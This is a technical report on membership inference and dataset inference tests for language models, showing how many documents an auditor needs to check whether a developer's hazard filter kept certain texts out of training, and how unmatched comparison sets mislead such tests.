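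Scoring more of a long document improves the test only up to a point. For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the researchers scored the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they scored 4,096. Scoring the rest of the paper added 0.003. Extra tokens average out random variation within a document, but for arXiv papers that variation accounted for only 9% of the variance in the results. The rest came from differences between papers, which scoring more tokens doesn't reduce.

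The 52% figure for StackExchange also depends on using the twin as the reference model. Min-K%, which uses no reference model, had an AUC of 0.513 on the same posts. Averaged over all document types, the test with separate thresholds detected 16.5% of members when the reference was the twin, 8.2% when it was the model trained from a different seed, and 2.8% when it was the earlier checkpoint.

The auditor's copy of a text may also differ from the developer's. In one part of the experiment, the team trained the model on text from the LaTeX source files of scientific papers, which contain typesetting commands, then scored text from PDFs of the same papers. The PDF versions showed only about 35% of the effect, with a wide margin of error (10% to 53%). An auditor who scores a PDF when the developer trained on another version could miss most of an already faint trace.

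### What later training erases

The treated model and the twin each have 24 saved checkpoints, so the KTH team could follow each document's trace over time. The trace was close to zero before the document entered training, then rose sharply and began to fade. About 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, and 19% remained after 12,000 to 16,000. The longer interval corresponds to roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens of other text, less than 1% of the length of OLMo's pretraining. These percentages are probably too high, because the first checkpoint came on average about 495 updates after each insertion, when some of the trace had already faded.

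Documents from early and late in the stage ended up about equally detectable, so someone who looked only at the finished model would have concluded that nothing fades. This happened because the *learning rate*, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, fell steadily to zero during the stage. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates reached an average peak of 0.0843 nats per token and kept 21% of it, while those inserted after update 20,000 reached only 0.0217 but kept 82%. Both groups therefore ended at about 0.018 nats per token.

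Most of a developer's training data comes earlier, in pretraining, and the KTH team did not have the resources to re-run those 4 trillion tokens. The higher learning rate in pretraining should leave a stronger initial trace of each document, but the model then trains on much more text, which can weaken that trace. How these effects balance over trillions of tokens is an open question, so the 3.8% should not be taken as an estimate for a page used early in pretraining.

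Developers also put a model through *post-training* before release, to make it follow instructions and answer as an assistant. The team applied the Allen Institute's full post-training recipe to both models. At the stage matching the released assistant, 89% of the average trace remained, but the AUC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697, and the reference ratio identified 4.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Post-training also changed which documents showed the trace, as a pair's results before and after it were only weakly correlated (0.32). The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for arXiv papers barely changed, ending at 0.737.

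### How copies change the odds

The team also inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times. Detection improved quickly after the second copy.

| Copies in the training data | Average rise per token (nats) | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 100% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level from 2 to 16 copies and 40 pairs at 32. With so few non-members, one or two scores determine the threshold. Detection still clearly rises with the number of copies, which makes deduplication important to an auditor. Reducing eight copies of a paper to one lowers the detection rate in this experiment from 79% to 6%, although the model has still trained on the paper. Software that deletes exact duplicates often leaves reformatted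 or lightly edited versions, so real documents probably fall between these cases.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Most of the scores above rely on one reference model or none. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) is the shadow-model method of Carlini and colleagues, and researchers often treat it as the strongest available. The auditor draws the shadow models' training sets at random from a common pool, so that any given document $x$ is in about half of them, and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on $x$ and another to the losses of the rest. If the tested model's loss on $x$ is $s$, the score is the height of the first curve at $s$ divided by the height of the second:

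$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

LiRA has a good theoretical basis in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, according to which no test with the same false positive rate has more power than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. But this guarantee requires the true distributions, which LiRA only estimates. LiRA also reduces the whole model to one number, the model's loss on $x$.

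Even this method can give only weak evidence when the two loss distributions overlap heavily, however precisely they are known. As an invented example, suppose that models trained on $x$ have an average loss of 2.98 on it, that other models have an average of 3.00, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the tested model's loss is 2.98, the ratio is 1.25, which raises a 50% probability of membership to 56%. If the loss is 3.00, the probability falls to 44%.

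In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier attacks on language models had failed because researchers lacked the compute to train reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. Doubling that to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of reference models was no longer limiting the attack.

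In the most realistic experiments, each model saw every document once and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The researchers expected the AUC to be roughly constant, as it would be if it depended only on the ratio of model size to data. Instead it went up and down with model size, with a high of 0.699 at 85 million parameters, a low of 0.547 at 489 million, and 0.654 at 604 million. The results of varying only the amount of data also did not fully fit the theory of Maini and colleagues. A model with 140 million parameters was easiest to attack after training on about 1 million documents and harder to attack after training on far fewer or far more.

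Repetition also made training documents easier to detect here. The AUC was 0.620 for a model trained with a single pass over its data. It rose to 0.744 when the same design was trained with two passes over half of the data, which kept the total number of tokens the same.

LiRA's verdicts on individual members were unstable. For many members, the chance of being correctly flagged was close to 50%, and it varied between training runs with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Changing the random seed, which sets the order of the batches, could turn a "member" verdict into "non-member". LiRA also confidently classified some members as non-members, so an auditor cannot assume that a confident "non-member" verdict is correct.

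In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found similar instability when they tested image classifiers and a model of shopping records, with 256 shadow models for each setup. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, LiRA at first found 10.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. When the researchers used standard techniques against *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training examples much better than new ones, the figure fell to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images lowered it to 0.5%. With these changes, the classifiers' accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

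A high loss is stronger evidence that a document was excluded when the model has overfit its training data. In the original LiRA paper, Carlini and colleagues found that the 1% of CIFAR-10 images on which one classifier had the highest loss were all non-members. The classifier had learned almost all of its training images, so it would rarely have had a high loss on any of them. A language model trained about once on each of trillions of tokens does not fit its documents nearly so closely. In the KTH experiment, a single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2%, and a member that was hard to predict before training remained hard to predict afterwards.

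Hayes and colleagues found that documents seen late in training were usually easier to detect, while in the KTH model the falling learning rate almost cancelled that advantage. The easiest documents to detect were often longer in the Hayes study but were short posts in the KTH study. In both studies, training on a document once left a trace that was clear in an average over thousands of documents, but even tests with far better reference models than any auditor could build missed most training documents or performed close to guessing.

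### When the auditor sees only text

If a service returns only generated text, an auditor can't see even the 2% change directly. The auditor can estimate a token's probability by counting how often it appears in repeated continuations, but a token with a probability of one half takes about 2,000 continuations to reduce the sampling error to the size of a 2% change. A token with a probability of 1 in 100 takes about 200,000. The errors partly average out over the thousands of tokens in a document, but estimating every token's probability this way would be very expensive.

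*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* describes a test that gives the model the first half of a text, generates 50 or 100 continuations, and measures how much of the true second half reappears in each one as matching runs of words. The researchers usually kept the highest score, reasoning that a model rarely reproduces a text closely by accident.

Results depended heavily on the benchmark. The coverage score had an AUC of 0.83 on GPT-4o when the members were old Wikipedia articles and the non-members were articles written after March 2024. The researchers warn that articles from different periods may differ in ways unrelated to training, so they built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same article summaries. On that benchmark, the AUC on GPT-4o fell to 0.55, and it ranged from 0.55 to 0.64 across all the models. For the open LLaMA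 models, the coverage score did at least as well as scores that use token probabilities. Some of the difficulty may come from the benchmark itself, since a new version can repeat sentences from the old one that the model was trained on.

Extraction, the alternative to a membership test, misses documents that such a test can find. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were, and estimated how many attempts it would take to make the model reproduce each one. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 for a 90% chance of success. *How much do language models memorize?* also reports cases in which the loss-based test scored 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero.

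### Which hazardous documents would be easiest to find?

None of these studies tested hazardous documents, so the answer has to be an inference from other kinds of text.

Membership tests would probably most easily detect a short, formulaic text that many websites had copied with small changes, such as a recipe passed between forums. Deduplication would leave several versions, so the model would be trained on the same wording many times. This assumes that the hazard filter missed most of the versions. A classifier tends to give similar scores to similar texts, so it may well keep or remove nearly all of them together. If its mistakes were random instead, a filter that caught 98% of copies would leave on average one in 50, and the document would be as hard to detect as one posted once.

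A single short post would be harder to detect. The StackExchange results suggest that a test could find perhaps half of such posts, but only with a reference model nearly identical to the tested one and with non-member posts from the same website. An auditor of a commercial model has no such reference model, and post-training removes much of the advantage.

A long technical paper that appeared online once would be among the hardest documents to detect. With the exact twin, the KTH team detected about 1 in 18 such papers using the reference ratio and 1 in 8 using the standardized ratio. Detection would be even less likely if the developer had trained on a different version of the file, or if the auditor could see only the model's answers. Much of the biology a developer would want to filter out is probably in papers like these.

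## How many documents a test needs

A test rarely detects a single long paper that a model trained on once, but an auditor who holds many papers can combine the evidence from them. In the KTH experiment, one exposure had an average effect of 0.0221 nats per token, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs. The average over $n$ pairs has the same expected value, but its standard deviation falls to $0.0309/\sqrt{n}$ if the pairs vary independently. With 25 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.0062, which puts the effect 3.6 standard deviations above zero, and with 100 pairs the effect is more than 7 above.

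Banaei and colleagues measured how quickly pooling documents improves a membership test. They repeatedly drew equally large groups of members and non-members and compared the groups' average scores. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20. The model trained from a different seed was almost as good a reference, with an AUC of 0.987 for groups of 20. The checkpoint from before the training stage was much worse, with an AUC of 0.771 for groups of 10, about the same as the twin's for single documents.

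*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper about detecting whether models trained on their own benchmarks, calls pooling items a "different and much easier statistical problem" than testing one item. This is true when the developer trained on the whole collection or none of it.

### Dataset inference, stage by stage

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) turned pooling into a full procedure for language models. In its setting, an author suspects that a company trained a model on their books, and a neutral arbiter can see the model's token probabilities.

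In stage 0, the author gives the arbiter two sets of texts. The *suspect set* holds texts the company may have used, such as published chapters. The *validation set* holds comparable texts the company cannot have seen, such as rejected drafts. The arbiter splits each set into parts A and B.

In stage 1, the arbiter runs the A parts through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each text. The scores include the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models, and comparisons with altered versions of the same text, such as ones with synonyms or typing errors. Many of the scores differ only in detail.

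In stage 2, the arbiter fits a linear regression that weights the 52 scores to predict whether a text comes from the suspect set (labeled 0) or the validation set (labeled 1). The regression combines the scores because no single score worked on every kind of text. Scores based on altered text, for example, had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers but 0.32 on PubMed abstracts.

In stage 3, the arbiter applies those weights to up to 1,000 texts from each B part to get one value per text, then runs a one-sided t-test on the two averages. A t-test divides the difference between averages by its estimated standard error. The arbiter rejects the null hypothesis that the company did not train on the suspect set if the p-value is below 0.1. The test uses fresh texts because the regression will always find some chance differences between the A parts, and those should not reappear in the B parts.

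The researchers tried this on Pythia, a family of open models, and the Pile, the public text collection used to train it. The Pile has 20 subsets, from arXiv papers to film subtitles, and its creators set aside validation texts for each. With 1,000 texts per subset, the test on the 12-billion-parameter model gave p-values below 0.001 for 19 subsets and 0.01 for PubMed Central. When the researchers compared two halves of the validation data, neither of which Pythia had trained on, every p-value was 0.58 or higher. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. The test was weaker on smaller models and on versions of Pythia trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed.

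These results may make the procedure look slightly better than it is. The team compared six ways of handling outliers, and three of them raised a false alarm (a p-value below 0.1) on at least one of 20 subsets of validation data. They recommend one that raised no false alarms, but they picked it using the same 20 subsets.

High p-values from this test are also easy to misread. The arbiter repeats the split into A and B ten times and combines the ten p-values:

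$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i)$$

If the company did not train on the texts and each of the ten splits gives a p-value of about 0.5, the combined value is 0.999. A combined value close to 1 is therefore not strong evidence of exclusion, because ten unremarkable results are enough to produce it. The formula also makes low combined values hard to reach. Ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40, and each would have to be about 0.01 for the combined value to fall below 0.1. This protects a company from a false accusation, but it also makes it easier for a company that did use the texts to pass.

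Dataset inference did less well in a 2026 retest. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues compared it with their own test of absence. They continued training the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 6 billion tokens of newer text mixed with several small datasets. They then ran dataset inference on five of these datasets, which had 500 to 650 short documents each. The table gives the p-values from dataset inference for the original model and for the model that had trained on the datasets.

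| Dataset | Model that did not train on it | Model that trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.395 | 0.022 |
| Common Crawl | 0.642 | 0.045 |
| Reddit | 0.437 | 0.064 |
| arXiv | 0.781 | 0.083 |
| PubMed | 0.604 | 0.775 |

The test detected two of the five datasets at a threshold of 0.05 and would have detected four at the original threshold of 0.1. The model was much smaller than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and the documents were at most 200 words long, so some loss of power is unsurprising. The PubMed result is a more serious failure, because the p-value was higher for the model that had trained on the data than for the one that had not. An auditor who took high p-values as a sign of exclusion would have been more confident that PubMed was excluded from the model that had trained on it.

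### The sample-size formula

An auditor can calculate in advance how many documents a pooled test needs. Suppose each suspect document has a matched non-member, and let $d$ be the average difference between their scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. In the KTH experiment, $d$ is 0.0221/0.0309, or about 0.71.

The test statistic is the average difference over $n$ pairs divided by its standard error. If the developer did not train on the documents, this statistic follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer trained on all of them, the curve is centered on $d\sqrt{n}$ instead. The auditor reports inclusion when the statistic exceeds $z_\alpha$, the point that the first curve exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a false alarm rate of 5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. To have an 80% chance of exceeding it when the documents are members,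 the center of the second curve must lie 0.842 above that point, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the value 0.842 standard deviations below its center. Writing $z_{\text{power}}$ for this second number,

$$d\sqrt{n} = z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}}}{d}\right)^2$$

With $d = 0.71$ this gives $(2.487/0.71)^2 = 12.3$, which rounds up to 13 pairs. Banaei and colleagues reported the same number and checked it by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs at random from their data. The test detected training in 81% of the draws.

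The number of pairs a test needs depends heavily on the reference model. With the model trained from a different seed, $d = 0.68$ and the test needs 14 pairs. With the checkpoint from before the training stage, $d = 0.27$ and it needs 87. A test that uses the standardized ratio with the different-seed model needs only 7. Post-training lowers $d$ from 0.71 to 0.55, which by the formula raises the requirement from 13 pairs to 21. For arXiv papers alone, $d$ is 0.61, which gives 17 pairs.

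An auditor of a commercial model usually has no suitable reference model. The KTH team's best score without one subtracts the model's expected log-probability from the actual value at each token. It had an AUC of 0.566. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.17 for randomly paired documents, so a test would need roughly 220 pairs. The loss score, with an AUC of 0.519, would need about 2,700. Both pair counts are rough conversions from AUC, and careful pairing should lower them.

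The usual target of 80% power suits someone making an accusation, but an auditor checking an exclusion would then pass one in five developers who trained on the whole collection. Raising the power to 95% takes 22 pairs at $d = 0.71$, and 99% takes 32. The two error rates are interchangeable in the formula, so 13 pairs also give 95% power if the auditor instead accepts a false alarm rate of 20%.

Splitting long documents into passages does little to reduce the number of documents a test needs. The formula assumes that the pairs vary independently, but passages from one paper share whatever makes that paper unusual. Most of the variation in the KTH study's arXiv papers is between papers rather than within them, so 20 passages from one paper provide little more information than one passage.

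### When only part of the collection leaked

So far the developer has trained on every suspect document or on none of them. If the leaked share is $f$, the removed documents contribute no effect on average, so the average difference shrinks to $f$ times its former size. If the variation between pairs stays the same, $d$ becomes $f \times d$, and

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}}}{f\,d}\right)^2$$

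The number of pairs needed grows as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the leaked share, so halving $f$ quadruples the necessary sample. The next table shows this report's own calculations from the KTH team's values, for 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate.

| Leaked share | Pairs needed with the exact twin | Pairs needed with the earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 87 |
| 50% | 50 | 350 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 8,700 |
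| 5% | 4,900 | 35,000 |
| 2% | 31,000 | 220,000 |
| 1% | 123,000 | 870,000 |

A better filter is therefore harder to audit. If it catches 90% of hazardous documents, an auditor with an ideal reference model needs to test about 1,200 hazardous documents to detect the 10% that got through. If it catches 99%, the auditor needs about 123,000, which may be more than exist on the subject.

Assuming unchanged variance is probably a little pessimistic. In the KTH experiment, the differences between pairs became more variable as the number of copies rose, which suggests that pairs containing no member vary less than pairs containing one. If the standard deviation were a fifth smaller, every sample size in the table would fall by about a third. At a leaked share of 2%, the auditor would still need almost 20,000 pairs with the twin.

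Few experiments have tested partial use of a dataset, but they show the expected loss of power. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) tested models retrained on random portions of four instruction datasets. With 75% of a dataset in training, the method missed one model on each of two datasets. With 50%, it missed models on all four, including three out of ten on two of them. Filtering would leave a far smaller share in training. The paper leaves the detection of small subsets to tests on individual documents, since a company that used one sample has hardly used the dataset. An auditor checking a hazard filter has to detect such a small subset, and tests on individual documents miss most documents that appeared only once in training.

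### Looking for documents that stand out

Averaging scores across 1,000 documents is a poor way to detect 20 leaked ones, because the other 980 add only noise. An auditor could instead count the documents that score above a high threshold and compare that count with the number expected if none had leaked.

If the filter removed everything, about 10 of the 1,000 documents will exceed a threshold with a 1% false positive rate by chance. The chance that 16 or more will exceed it is less than 5%, so the auditor can report a leak at 16. The table compares this count with a test of the average when 20 documents leaked. It uses the KTH detection rates with the twin as reference, and the calculations are again this report's own.

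| Documents | Share of members above the threshold | Chance that the count reveals the leak | Chance that the average reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, one threshold | 3.8% | 7% | 12% |
| StackExchange posts only | 52% | about 90% | about 30% |

For the mixed documents, counting does no better than averaging, and both have detection rates close to the 5% false-alarm rate. Twenty leaked documents add less than one detection to the ten false ones. Banaei and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to a broad shift of the whole population, which leaves no separate group of exposed documents for a threshold to pick out. By contrast, twenty leaked StackExchange posts add about ten detections, doubling the count.

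The 90% figure assumes that the auditor knows exactly where the 1% threshold lies. If the auditor has to estimate it from 1,000 matched non-members, error in that estimate lowers the chance of detecting the leak to somewhere near 60%. The estimate for the average also assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

Counting shows at best that some documents leaked, not which ones. To identify them, the auditor has to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged documents that are really non-members. The false positive rate is instead the share of non-members that the test flags. If an auditor tests 20 members and 980 non-members at a 1% false positive rate, the test wrongly flags about ten documents. If it finds only one of the members, about ten of its eleven flags are wrong.

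The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor computes a p-value for each of $n$ documents and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $qk/n$, where $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate, and flags the $k$ documents with the smallest p-values. A document whose p-value would be convincing on its own may not be flagged in a pool of thousands, because some of the others are likely to have p-values that small by chance.

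Banaei and colleagues applied the procedure with $q = 0.05$ to pools in which they controlled the share of members, comparing every candidate with 3,865 known non-members. With the plain reference ratio, they identified no members, even when half of the pool were members. With the standardized ratio, they identified on average 54 of 4,832 members in pools that were half members, about 2 when members made up 20%, and essentially none at 5% or below. Screening each type of document separately raised the count for half-member pools from 54 to 1,265, but at a 5% share it still identified only 5 members, and none among arXiv papers.

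The test is limited partly by how many non-members the auditor has for comparison. The team computed a document's p-value by counting the comparison non-members that scored at least as high, adding one, and dividing by the total number of comparison non-members plus one. With 1,000 of them, no p-value can be smaller than 1/1,001. In a pool of 1,000 suspects with $q = 0.05$, the auditor can name documents with that p-value only if at least 20 share it. If exactly 20 documents leaked, each would have to outscore all 1,000 comparison non-members, unless some non-members among the suspects did so too. To name just one document, the auditor would need about 20,000 comparison non-members.

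*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar correction to existing membership tests. It tests the method on image classifiers, not language models, and the method requires training substitute models on data from the same distribution, which an auditor of a large language model cannot do. On CIFAR-10 images, with half of the candidates non-members and a permitted false discovery rate of 15%, the actual rate was 14.5%. The decision rule then declares every unflagged image a non-member, but the guarantee limits only the mistakes among flagged images, not the number of members wrongly declared non-members.

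### When the test flags nothing

Under the *rule of three*, if an event does not occur in $n$ independent trials, its rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, a safety inspector who finds no defects in 1,000 items can be 95% confident that the defect rate is at most about 0.3%.

An auditor who finds no trace of 1,000 documents might hope to do the same, but a membership test can miss a leaked document, so the rule needs an extra term. Let $t$ be the chance that the test detects a document that leaked, and suppose for now that it never flags a non-member. A randomly chosen suspect then triggers the test with probability $f \times t$. The chance that none of the $n$ suspects does so is

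$$(1 - ft)^n \approx e^{-nft}$$

This equals 5% when $nft$ is about 3. If the auditor sees no detections, the 95% upper limit on the leaked share is therefore

$$f \lesssim \frac{3}{n\,t}$$

With 1,000 documents and a perfect test, the limit is 0.3%. It rises to 0.6% at the 52% detection rate for StackExchange posts, 5.5% at the 5.5% rate for arXiv papers, and 7.9% at the 3.8% rate for all types together.

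These limits are not valid, because each of those detection rates comes with a 1% false positive rate. Among 1,000 non-members, the test will flag about ten, and the chance that it flags none is less than 1 in 20,000. An auditor who uses this threshold will therefore almost never get the zero flags that the rule of three requires, even if the filter removed every document.

Instead, the auditor has to check whether the test flags more documents than false positives would explain. Suppose it flags exactly ten, the number expected for a perfect filter. Because such counts vary randomly, the true expected number could be as high as about 17, again with 95% confidence, which leaves room for seven extra flags. At a 3.8% detection rate, each percentage point of leaked share adds only 0.28 flags, because each leaked document replaces a non-member that had a 1% chance of being flagged. Seven extra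 flags would correspond to a leaked share of about 25%, three times the limit from the rule of three. For the StackExchange posts, the corrected limit is 1.4%, which is still informative.

Raising the threshold to reduce false positives also makes the test flag fewer members, because the two groups' scores overlap almost completely for documents seen once. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test still flags on average one of every 1,000 non-members and has only a 37% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, the reference ratio finds just 0.19% of members, and the formula gives an upper limit of 158%, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 100%. The standardized ratio finds 2.94%, which gives a limit of about 10%.

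Extraction is closer to what the rule needs because it almost never produces a false positive. But its detection rate for documents seen once is unknown and probably tiny. If a model would reproduce one leaked paper in 1,000, a test of 1,000 papers could find no verbatim text even if all of them had leaked. The rule works best for documents with many copies in the training data, and the KTH test found such documents far more often.

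The rule also needs a value for $t$ that is accurate for the suspect documents and the model under test. An auditor who uses the 52% from StackExchange posts for virology papers would report a limit about ten times too low, before any correction for false positives.

### The auditor's 1,000 documents

Suppose an auditor holds 1,000 documents that a filter should have removed and has found a matched non-member for each one, which is optimistic. The auditor can then estimate what a pooled test of the average difference would show at the 5% level. These estimates are original calculations from the KTH values and again assume that the variance is unchanged.

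| Leaked share | Leaked documents | Chance of detection with the exact twin | Chance of detection with the earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5% (false alarm) | 5% (false alarm) |
| 1% | 10 | 8% | 6% |
| 2% | 20 | 12% | 7% |
| 5% | 50 | 30% | 11% |
| 10% | 100 | 73% | 21% |
| 20% | 200 | over 99% | 52% |

A non-significant result would be good evidence that the developer did not train on the whole collection. If 20 documents (2%) leaked, however, the auditor would still get a non-significant result 88% of the time, even with a reference model that no outsider has. By Bayes' rule, an auditor who thinks this leak and a perfect filter equally likely should lower the probability of the leak only from 50% to 48% after such a result.

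A yes-or-no test also discards information, and several researchers have tried to estimate the leaked share directly. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) does so by comparing three averages. If $\hat\mu_0$ is the average score of known non-members, $\hat\mu_1$ that of known members, and $\hat\mu_{\text{test}}$ that of the suspect documents, the share of suspects in the training data is approximately

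$$\hat f = \frac{\hat\mu_{\text{test}} - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0}$$

If the suspects score a tenth of the way from the non-members to the members, the estimated leaked share is 10%. With 1,000 matched pairs, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way using the exact twin and about 23 using the earlier checkpoint. If the estimate from the twin were zero, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the leaked share is below about 7%. That is more useful than "not significant", but the test could not distinguish a filter that leaked 2% from one that leaked nothing.

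The estimate also needs known members. The paper suggests texts from public collections the developer is known to have used, or passages the model can reproduce word for word. The second source is risky because memorized passages score much higher than ordinary members, which makes $\hat\mu_1$ too high and the estimated leak too small. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, do without confirmed members and non-members by generating synthetic non-members, but they tested their method on image generators.

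Because the sample size grows as $1/f^2$, an auditor can detect leaks more easily by testing a small group of documents where they are concentrated. A filter's mistakes should be most common among documents that its classifier scored just below the cutoff for removal. Suppose that all 20 leaked documents are among 100 such borderline cases, a leaked share of 20%. A test of those 100 pairs with the twin would detect the leak 41% of the time, compared with 12% for all 1,000. The auditor has to choose the group before seeing any results, because trying many groups will eventually produce a significant result by chance. Choosing it well also requires the classifier's scores, which only the developer has unless it publishes the filter.

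## How unmatched comparison documents mislead a test

The sample-size calculations assume that the auditor has a matched non-member for every suspect document. If the two groups differ in some other way that affects the model's scores, that difference can look like an effect of training or cancel a real one.

### How non-members set the threshold

A score means little by itself. An average log-probability of −2.3 per token might be high for a virology paper and low for a news story. The auditor therefore scores documents known to be outside the training data and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, say 5%, exceed. The choice of these documents determines how high a suspect document has to score before the test flags it.

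In this invented example, the suspect documents are technical papers. The loss scores of papers the model did not train on follow a bell curve with an average of −2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Training on a paper raises its score by 0.40, a large effect that took more than 16 copies of a paper in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. The auditor uses one of three sets of non-members, whose scores have the same standard deviation but different averages.

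| Non-members used for comparison | Their average score | Threshold | Excluded papers flagged | Included papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder for the model | −2.80 | −2.47 | 44% | 97% |
| Matched | −2.50 | −2.17 | 5% | 64% |
| Easier for the model | −2.20 | −1.87 | 0.1% | 13% |

In all three cases, 5% of the comparison documents exceed the threshold, so the auditor reports a false positive rate of 5%. With the harder texts, the true rate is 44%, and a filter that removed every paper would appear to have leaked. With the easier texts, the test flags almost no excluded papers but also misses 87% of the included ones. The auditor may not notice these misses and may wrongly conclude that the filter worked, because a working filter would also result in almost no flags.

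### Tests that detected the date

Early membership tests of language models often used comparison documents that were too hard to predict. The Min-K% paper introduced a benchmark called WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and whose non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. A model trained between those dates cannot have trained on the newer pages. But its training data also contains nothing about the events they describe, so those pages would be harder for it to predict than older pages even if it had trained on neither group.

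In their 2024 paper on dataset inference, Maini and colleagues tested whether Min-K% was detecting membership or document age. Its AUC on WikiMIA was close to 0.7 for the Pythia models. When they instead took members and non-members from the Wikipedia pages in the Pile's training and validation sets, which cover the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. It also varied between 0.4 and 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile. On arXiv papers and one collection of web pages, it was close to 0.4, so non-members tended to score higher than members.

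They also replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia pages from the Pile's validation set, which Pythia had not trained on, and kept the newer pages. Neither group now contained any members, so a membership test should have had an AUC of 0.5. Min-K% again reached about 0.7, so the difference in the pages' dates was enough to produce the entire original result.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that many other benchmarks had similar flaws. They built "blind" classifiers, which guess whether a text is a member without querying the model. One guessed "member" if the text contained no date later than 2022. On WikiMIA it found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, more than the best published test had found with access to a model. A classifier that used only the words each page contained found 94.7%. The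 table gives results for six of their eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 | Pages from 2023 onwards | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorized | Books from 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all dates | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
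| arXiv, adjacent months | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gutenberg | Old books that Project Gutenberg had posted by February 2019 | Books of similar age that it posted later | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | English captions from an image collection | Captions that software had translated into English | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

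The published tests may still have detected something about membership despite these results. The blind classifiers had an advantage, since most of them learned from labelled members and non-members, and a lead of 2.7% to 2.5% is tiny. But when a test does worse than a classifier with no access to the model, its score is not evidence that it drew any information from the model.

### Why collecting similar documents is not enough

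Several of these benchmarks were attempts to fix the date problem. In the first arXiv benchmark, the non-members came from the month just after the training cutoff, but the members included much older papers. Das and colleagues guessed "member" for any paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6% of members with no false positives.

The second arXiv benchmark compared papers from adjacent months, but the March papers were still about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting label for a computer vision conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the conference's deadline was 8 March. Zhang and colleagues point out that a narrow window also makes it less certain which papers are members. A developer may have downloaded arXiv long before the model's official cutoff date, in which case the papers from the final month are not members. Some developers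 also say that their data include material from after the cutoff, so a later paper may be a member.

The Gutenberg benchmark matched members and non-members by publication date, but the two groups still differed because Project Gutenberg had changed the text it puts at the start of each book, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". Das and colleagues still found 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate when they used only the books' own text.

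LAION-MI is more troubling, because its creators tried to select captions so that a classifier could not tell members from non-members. They succeeded on average, but a few members remained easy to identify. For example, 0.3% of the members contained a non-breaking space, which the translation software could not produce, and none of the non-members did. A few such outliers matter a great deal at a 1% false positive rate, because the result then depends on the highest-scoring documents.

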